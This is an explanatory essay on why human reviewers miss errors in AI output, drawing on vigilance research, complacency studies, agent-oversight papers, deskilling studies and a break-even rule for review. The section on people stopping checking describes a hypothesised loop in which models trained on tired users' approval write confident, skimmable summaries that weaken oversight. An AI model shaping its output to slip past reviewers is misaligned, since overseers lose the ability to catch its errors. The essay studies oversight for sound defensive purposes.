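When a hospital switches to a better model, its reviewers have fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch. A better model probably stops making obvious mistakes first, so the ones it still makes look more plausible. People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear, and they pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works. Psychologists had studied both problems for decades before people began reviewing the output of language models.

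### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They missed more submarines the longer they watched. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* explains that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours. They had to report when the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half hour. Their detection rate fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly.

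Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. False alarms often fall along with detections, which suggests that people become less willing to report anything, not necessarily less able to see the signal. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found a loss of ability as well. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes newer experiments in which only reluctance to report and brief lapses of attention reliably explained the decline.

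The effect may be weaker in ordinary review, because a draft report stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it, while a double jump is over in a moment. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. (This is Raymond Klein, not the Klein who studied fire commanders.)

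*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in English breast screening in which two people read each batch of mammograms, either in the same order or in opposite orders. If attention faded during a batch, readers using opposite orders should have found more cancers, because one would be fresh when the other was tired. Among almost 1.2 million women, the detection rate was about 0.9% either way.

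Training gives limited protection against fading attention. The radar observers' attention faded even though they had trained extensively and were presumably motivated. The National Academies also describe an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made a simple detection task automatic, after which performance stayed steady. But a reviewer who has to work out whether a conclusion follows from the data can't make much of that work automatic.

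### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation. People who rarely find a target give up each search sooner, and they raise their threshold, wanting stronger evidence before they say that a target is there.

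Suppose a reviewer scores every output by how suspicious it looks. Wrong outputs score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of correct outputs, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold above which to object. Suppose also that the two averages are two standard deviations apart (a d′ of 2) and that ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong.

| Where the reviewer sets the threshold | Errors caught, of 10 | Right outputs flagged, of 990 |
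|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | about 8 | 157 |
| At the average score of a wrong output | 5 | 23 |
| Where the total number of mistakes is lowest | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones in every row. But with the halfway threshold, 19 out of 20 objections are mistaken, and most people would respond by objecting less readily. A reviewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would let nine of the ten errors through. If 5% of the outputs were wrong instead of 1%, the same reviewer would catch about a third of the errors. So catching a smaller share of errors can be a sensible response to a better model, as long as a missed error does no more harm than a false alarm. In medicine, a missed error often does much more harm.

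Some of the misses in these experiments are hasty key presses. People caught many of their own mistakes when researchers let them correct their last answer. But the effect also appears in professional searchers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Professional experience didn't remove the effect, although the study can't show whether it made the effect smaller.

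People may miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen airport luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A model with an overall error rate of 5% can still make particular kinds of error less than 0.15% of the time.

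On Wolfe's figures, a better model leaves fewer errors after review. A reviewer would miss 16 errors in 1,000 outputs if the model's error rate were 10%, and only three if it were 1%. In the luggage figures, though, making an item ten times rarer hardly reduces the number missed. Among 100,000 bags, players would miss about 80 examples of an item that appears 1% of the time and about 73 of one that appears 0.1% of the time. The rare items may have been harder to see for other reasons, and luggage isn't text, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

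### Automation that nearly always works

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers kept a moving target centred and managed fuel levels by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges and dealt with faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to notice. They caught 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept switching between high and low.

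In a second experiment, the volunteers watched only the gauges, and they caught the failures very well whether or not reliability varied. So the people in the first experiment could spot the failures, but had turned their attention to the jobs that seemed to need it more. A radiologist who checks drafts between phone calls is in a similar position. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online reference article, describes later work by Molloy and Parasuraman in which operators were slow to notice even a single failure.

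Experience does not seem to prevent complacency. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem. The heart-sound trial, in which few physicians noticed that the AI had become useless, suggests the same about doctors.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew out the consequences for industry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they keep a person to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Mackworth's work had shown that people can't watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens. An alarm could watch instead, but then somebody would have to notice when the alarm failed. And if a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person,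 that person is badly placed to judge whether its decisions are right. Automation therefore leaves people with the task they do worst, and the better the automation is, the worse they are likely to do it. (Bainbridge also worried that operators would lose their skills.)

Bainbridge was thinking of control rooms, where an operator may have nothing to do for hours, whereas someone reviewing a model's work must decide on every output. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people in this more active role by having 36 participants each write six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

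People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result (39%). In 65 cases they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the code would have returned a balance other than zero. In five of the 35 cases, people misread the evidence.

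When people missed a defect, they usually still felt sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience using AI agents made no detectable difference.

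Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective, so this experiment didn't test how well people watch for rare failures. The results support Bainbridge's conclusion that people check automated work poorly, but for a different reason. The participants kept working, and mostly failed because they didn't test the right thing.

Doctors showed a similar pattern in an October 2026 trial at a children's emergency department, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers built from standard templates or drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but caught only six of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

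An unsupported statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but the doctor can easily read past a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it is still a real medical term where one belongs. The doctors presumably knew most of the abbreviations. Errors were common, at 44 in 58 drafts, so rarity can't explain why doctors caught 82% of the unsupported statements and only 27% of the wrong expansions. None of the discrepancies left in the final medical records was seriously consequential, and families understood the papers equally well in both groups.

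A study at the hospital system NYU Langone found signs of the same problem. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's), residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries, but the senior doctors who read the notes afterwards flagged more inaccuracies in those that started as AI drafts. The senior doctors may have caught the errors because of their experience, or just because they were a second set of readers.

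### When people stop checking

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked its output less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry and when the system had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another described giving an agent a task, doing something else and coming back to look at the result. Some had decided not to check and thought this was reasonable. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, including one who found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

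A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct output came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, users of a model that is right 99 times out of 100 would have very little reason to stay careful.

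Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of agents is itself to blame. Users are supposed to supervise an agent while also trying to get a job done. The agent asks for permission so often that they start approving requests without reading them. It also produces plans, reasoning and records of its tool use faster than anyone can follow. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and work completed, so they have little reason to slow an agent down to make it easier to supervise.

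They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train on user approval as a sign of good work, tired users who approve anything fluent will train the model to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would then make careful review less likely.

There is good evidence for parts of this argument. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how software developers supervise agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened. The amount of material also can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the programming experiment had only one short function to check at a time and still missed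 most of the silent defects.

### More output in the same hours

The volume of code to review is growing fast. Infobae reported in October 2026, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers still spent the same number of hours on review, a change that once got an hour would get about 80 seconds.

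Engineers now write less code themselves, so they can spend more of the day reviewing. If an engineer who used to review for one hour a day now did so for eight, the time spent on each line would still fall by more than 80%, because keeping it constant would take 45 hours of review a day.

These sums exaggerate the problem if much of the new code is routine, or if tests and other models do part of the checking. They also don't measure what engineers do. But people seem to use the time they save to produce more. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, engineers and researchers reported spending slightly less time on each type of task and producing considerably more. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying he submitted 22 sets of code changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. In an eight-hour day, 27 sets leave under 18 minutes for each, including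 the time spent telling the model what to do.

Errors can become rarer per line of code while their total number grows. If a new model makes a fifth as many errors per line but the company produces 45 times as much code, there are nine times as many errors, scattered among many more correct lines. A faster pace may itself make reviewers miss more errors. The National Academies report that people detect fewer signals when events go by faster, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. The experiments behind this finding used simple displays and set the pace for people, while an engineer reviewing code can stop and reread.

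### Planting known errors

Real threats are rare in airport luggage, so software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. This lets airports measure how many threats each screener catches, and it gives screeners something to find more often. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting errors into an agent's output in the same way, and treating a run of misses as a reason for a break, a change of task or more training.

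Some evidence suggests that finding more targets keeps people alert. In one of Wolfe's later studies, 125 newly trained airport screeners searched simulated bags. They found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. In the set with frequent threats, they were also told whether each answer was right. Afterward, they did better on another set with few threats than they had at the start. Everyone did the sets in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But the National Academies cite several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals were then frequent or rare.

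Planting errors needn't take much of a reviewer's time. Someone who reads 2,600 model outputs in six months would see only 26 real errors at an error rate of 1%. Adding 100 outputs with planted errors would mean about 4% more reading and would raise the share of wrong outputs to nearly 5%. If the reviewer caught 60 of the 100, the hospital could estimate that the reviewer catches between 50% and 69% of such errors.

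The estimate depends on which errors are planted. In the discharge trial, a hospital that had planted only unsupported statements might have concluded that its doctors caught four in five errors, while one that had planted only wrong abbreviations would have estimated about one in four. The best errors to plant are probably the model's own past mistakes, in the proportions in which it made them. The hospital must also count false alarms, since frequent planted errors could make reviewers too suspicious, and it needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they reach a patient. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

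### Shorter sessions

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call in the middle of the watch, could reduce or remove the decline in attention. Telling people how they were doing also worked, but urging them to concentrate didn't. The Royal Air Force shortened radar operators' shifts in response to these findings. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

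This is strong evidence about people who watch a display for brief signals, but the breast-screening trial suggests it is weaker evidence about people who read drafts at their own pace. A rest doesn't make errors more common, so a reviewer who has stopped expecting them may come back refreshed and still not expect them. If an organisation shortens sessions without hiring more reviewers, they will have even less time for each output. Breaks probably help most where people approve an agent's actions as it works, since that is the modern job most like watching a radar screen.

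### Reviewing only some cases

An organisation could instead stop asking people to check everything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents take some actions without approval and saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, with software checking whatever it can. They argue for this but don't test it.

Suppose software picks out the 100 most doubtful of 1,000 outputs, and these contain seven of the ten errors. Errors now make up 7% of what the reviewer reads. If the catch rate rises from 70% to 84%, roughly as in Wolfe's experiment, the reviewer catches about six errors. At the 70% rate, the reviewer would have caught seven by reading all 1,000 outputs. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only seven by reading the 100 that the software selected.

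The comparison changes if a reviewer who reads everything has only seconds for each output. That reviewer might catch three of the ten errors, and would do much better with ten times as long for each of the 100. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the code.

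This approach depends on how well the software chooses which outputs people review. The software may also miss errors that look right to a person, and it might never have sent the wrongly expanded abbreviations to a doctor. The organisation should therefore also have someone carefully read a random sample of the other 900 outputs to estimate how many errors the software misses.

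## Whether working with models weakens the skill to check them

When software decides which outputs people look at, reviewers can spend longer on the doubtful ones. But they also handle far fewer cases themselves, and handling cases is how they learned to recognise wrong answers. This could weaken review in two ways. Experienced people may lose a skill they no longer use (deskilling), and beginners may never acquire it. To study deskilling, researchers have to test experienced people without a model before and after they start using one. To study the effect on beginners, they have to compare those who learn with a model and those who learn without one.

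### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compare how the same doctors worked without the AI before and after they began using it.

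The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before doctors started using it with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Patients were also slightly younger in the second period,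 although adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, which would be expected if those high rates were partly luck.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the 28.4% before they had it. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised the rate by about eight points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without AI. But a change in patients or workload would also explain why the rates with and without AI were both lower than before.

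Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed how they searched rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The study includes only about 39 examinations with AI per doctor, and someone with 27 years' experience is unlikely to forget that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change skill reallocation, meaning that people practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to the rest of the job. They think it becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads.

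Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
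|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate was significantly different after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a small improvement to a fall in their rate to about 23%.

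Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, but most organisations that adopt a model will keep using it, as the Polish clinics did.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed one hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched patients, doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding them improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI.

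*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate could stay level while doctors got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill by working with AI comes mainly from one study, and the two studies closest to a replication did not find this effect. All three measured how well doctors find growths without AI. A reviewer needs that ability, but none of the studies tested whether doctors became better or worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

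### What pilots lose

In a reply printed beside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and draw a parallel with aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. They cite a 2016 paper by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

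Mental skills may be more fragile than manual ones. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

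Recognising a failed instrument is the closest of these tasks to catching a model's error. But Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots and did not know how well those pilots had done such tasks earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at them.

### Learning a new programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the second process, in which people fail to acquire a skill. They asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were beginners only at Trio.

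The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, with instructions to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are also skills a person needs to check code a model has written.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some developers in the AI group spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think that solving these themselves helped them learn.

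The researchers watched recordings of everyone's screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What developers with AI did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
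| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by working themselves, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |

The first three groups scored about as well as the developers without AI, or better. The groups in the first and fourth rows both let the assistant write the code, but differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it. The slowest group also learned the least, so spending longer on a task doesn't guarantee learning.

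With about 26 people divided among six groups, these averages are very uncertain. The developers also chose their own approach. Someone curious about a new library, or quick to understand it, may ask better questions and would probably have scored well anyway. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the study is evidence that giving people the assistant reduced learning on average, under time pressure and over less than an hour. It can't show that telling the others to ask questions would have closed the gap.

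Later research mostly agrees that the way people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI increased productivity but had no significant effect on learning. It also describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better during mathematics practice but worse in a later exam than students who had practised without it. The students who had used ChatGPT did not realise they had learned less.

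Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practice records that suggested heavier reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users on the team lists for two major programming competitions. These stronger programmers may have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it, or the competitions may have selected people who practised that way.

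### Fewer hard cases and fewer beginners

Even a trainee who uses a model sensibly may see too few hard cases. Suppose a person becomes a good reviewer after handling 5,000 of them. At 20 a week, 50 weeks a year, that takes five years. If a model handles nine in ten of those cases, the trainee handles two a week and needs 50 years. The 5,000 figure is arbitrary, but the trainee would need ten times as long with any target.

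This assumes that the trainee learns nothing from the 18 cases the model handles. If the trainee reviews those outputs and learns a quarter as much from each review as from handling a case, the week teaches as much as handling 6.5 cases, and the training takes about 15 years. The quarter is a guess, but there is some reason to think that reviewing a case teaches less than handling one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points to the generation effect, which is that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it.

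Some organisations may also be taking on fewer trainees. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. One, which used résumés and job advertisements, found that junior roles were shrinking in work exposed to AI because companies were hiring fewer juniors. The other found that AI reduced employment most at entry level, while senior positions were fairly stable. Rousse and Scapini acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the explanation. For example, companies may have cut junior hiring partly because of higher interest rates or earlier overhiring.

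A company that hires fewer juniors may not notice a shortage of reviewers for years, because its current experts can still do the work. Similarly, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of how people use AI show how they apply the skills they already have, but reveal little about whether others are acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper concludes that nobody is measuring the right thing to find out whether AI is eroding learning at scale, though it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

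### People who learned from machines

Working with AI can also teach people skills that they keep. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff solved about 15% more problems per hour when an AI suggested replies. During software outages that cut off the suggestions, staff who had used the system for some time still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it. The AI had learned from the company's best workers, so its suggestions probably passed on some of their tacit knowledge.

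Other workers have not kept their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which AI improved people's workplace writing, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks they then did alone. They also cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data-science tasks with AI but not after losing access to it. A support worker can learn a good way to calm a customer by using it a few times, but someone who has AI write their code may never see how the code works.

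Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to assess millions of moves from professional games since 1950. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than before. They could study the programs' choices at home but had to play their matches without help, so they had a strong reason to understand a move and not just copy it. Go also gives much clearer feedback than most professional work.

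Teachers can design AI to encourage the same kind of study. Maier and colleagues report that one AI tutor that followed good teaching practice produced better results than active learning in a classroom, and that in another study AI-written math hints taught students about as much as hints from human tutors. In the experiment with high-school students, a version of the assistant that gave hints but not full answers prevented the loss in exam performance.

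All of these people learned to do a task better. A good tutor gives mostly correct explanations, and a student could learn a great deal from it without practising noticing its mistakes.

### Rousse and Scapini on the future of expertise

Rousse and Scapini argue that AI is changing what experts do more than it is making them unnecessary. They expect experts increasingly to direct AI systems, judge the results and take responsibility for work they may not be able to do themselves, a practice Rousse and Scapini call orchestration. Their argument builds on the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise.

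They describe three stages for people who were already experts before AI arrived. In awakening, the expert realises that the work has changed and their old intuitions may not apply. In calibration, the expert learns where the AI is reliable by trying it on low-stakes tasks and checking the results against standards they already know. In reimagination, the expert asks whether the job should keep its present form.

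Their main example is Maya, an accountant with 15 years' experience at a restaurant chain, whose managers gave her three months to build a system for analysing revenue. She had never used the software and could not program. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code and nothing worked. She made progress after she began asking it to explain the steps, and after other professionals in an online group helped her with problems it could not solve. She caught errors by comparing the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, and she noticed when ChatGPT gave her figures for the whole year instead of the days she had asked about.

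Maya's case shows that someone can check work they couldn't have produced, but she had two advantages that a beginner might lack. She knew the business well, and she had reliable figures to compare the results with. Neither would have helped her find a security flaw in the code. Hers is also a single case, from one author's consulting work.

Rousse and Scapini recognise that the people who can now direct AI well developed their judgement in jobs that AI may be removing, so fewer people could develop that expertise in future. They propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which beginners do some of the work themselves and compare AI outputs with known examples, while experienced people explain what is wrong with a bad output and why. A trainee accountant, for example, would do enough reconciliations by hand to notice when something looked odd, but would not need to do them all. Organisations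 would have to protect junior positions even if a model could do the same work more cheaply.

They also argue that responsibility should stay with people however capable AI becomes. Someone who delivers work promises to stand behind it, to listen if it fails and to put things right. This is a reason to keep people accountable for the result, but it doesn't show that they will be good at finding errors, because a person can sincerely promise to repair a mistake they had no chance of noticing.

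Rousse and Scapini's account of how expertise is changing seems plausible, and the apprenticeship they propose fits what researchers know about practice and feedback. But they report no test of it, and the hiring studies they rely on cannot show whether the next generation of reviewers will be worse.

### Ways to preserve the skill

The most common suggestion for preserving the skill is regular work without the model. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and the results with long-haul pilots also suggest that recent practice matters. But in the second period of the Polish study, the doctors did 47% of the examinations without AI, far more unassisted work than most organisations would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, regular unassisted work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also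 split their time between rooms with and without AI, and their performance did not decline. To find out whether unassisted work preserves the skill, researchers would have to assign doctors to different amounts of it and compare them later.

Simulation could replace some of the cases that a model takes away. In the illustration, a trainee who handled two real cases a week and ten from an archive would reach 5,000 in a little over eight years instead of 50. The studies of pilots suggest that simulator sessions should include mental work, such as diagnosing a failed instrument, as well as flying by hand. But there is only indirect evidence that simulated practice preserves people's ability to catch a model's errors.

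Rousse and Scapini recommend shared libraries of past AI failures, so that beginners can practise diagnosing errors. The airport screeners became better at finding rare threats after a session with many threats, which offers some support for this. Such a library would also need correct outputs, and new cases for each new model.

The best-tested remedies change how people use AI while they are learning. Assistants that withhold answers can protect learning, but Maier and colleagues note that they can also discourage weaker students, and that students may turn to another assistant. Their experiment therefore let learners decide whether to ask for full answers. The 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what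 this meant for their learning. Others could earn ten points for a correct answer with little or no help, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the full answer.

The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 50%. A learner who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of each would ask for the answer 32% of the time and get 60% of the test right. The researchers found no evidence that the points made a difference. The benefit may not carry over from fractions to radiology, and it may not last, since the test came straight after the practice.

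Organisations also need to check whether their staff's skills are declining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky advise managers to test whether staff can still spot errors, and not to judge them only by the quality of the finished work. In the theoretical model they developed with James Siderius, the risk is greatest when AI is usually right but still makes mistakes, because people are tempted to pass on its work unchecked. The model also suggests that training can have a drawback, because people who can easily relearn a skill may take less care to keep it.

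## What human review adds when the model outperforms the reviewer

A reviewer can become less useful without losing any skill, because the model may improve faster than they do. Once the model is right more often than the reviewer, many of the reviewer's objections will be mistaken. Review can still raise accuracy, but only if the reviewer rarely overrules correct answers.

### The break-even rule

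Review changes accuracy by e·c − (1 − e)·w, so it helps only if

w < e·c/(1 − e)

The right-hand side is the highest wrongful override rate a reviewer can have before review lowers accuracy. The last column of the table is for the reviewer from the first section, who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers.

| Model error rate (e) | Highest w if c = 40% | Highest w if c = 60% | Effect of a reviewer with c = 60% and w = 2%, per 1,000 outputs |
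|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 42 more right answers |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 11 more |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 14 fewer |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 19 fewer |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but at an error rate of 1% there are only ten errors to fix and 990 right answers to spoil. Even if this reviewer corrected all ten errors, accuracy would be lower than without review. When errors are this rare, experience would help most by making people less likely to change right answers, and there is little evidence that it does.

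The rule treats w and c as fixed, but both fall when errors are rare, because people object less. The rule also counts all mistakes equally. If correcting an error does k times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm, the limit on w is k times as high. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer in the table would be worth having if k were above 3.3. A hospital might well think that a missed cancer is more than 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. But reviewers can also cause the more serious kind of mistake, as the second readers in the mammography experiment sometimes did.

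An organisation could lower w by asking a second person to check each objection. When the model's error rate is 1%, the reviewer in the table overrules it about 26 times in 1,000 outputs, rightly in six cases and wrongly in 20. If a colleague upheld 80% of the right objections and 10% of the wrong ones, review would fix about five errors and replace two right answers with wrong ones. The colleague would have to read only about 26 of the 1,000 outputs.

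### Combining people with better models

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that compared people, AI and the two together. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone.

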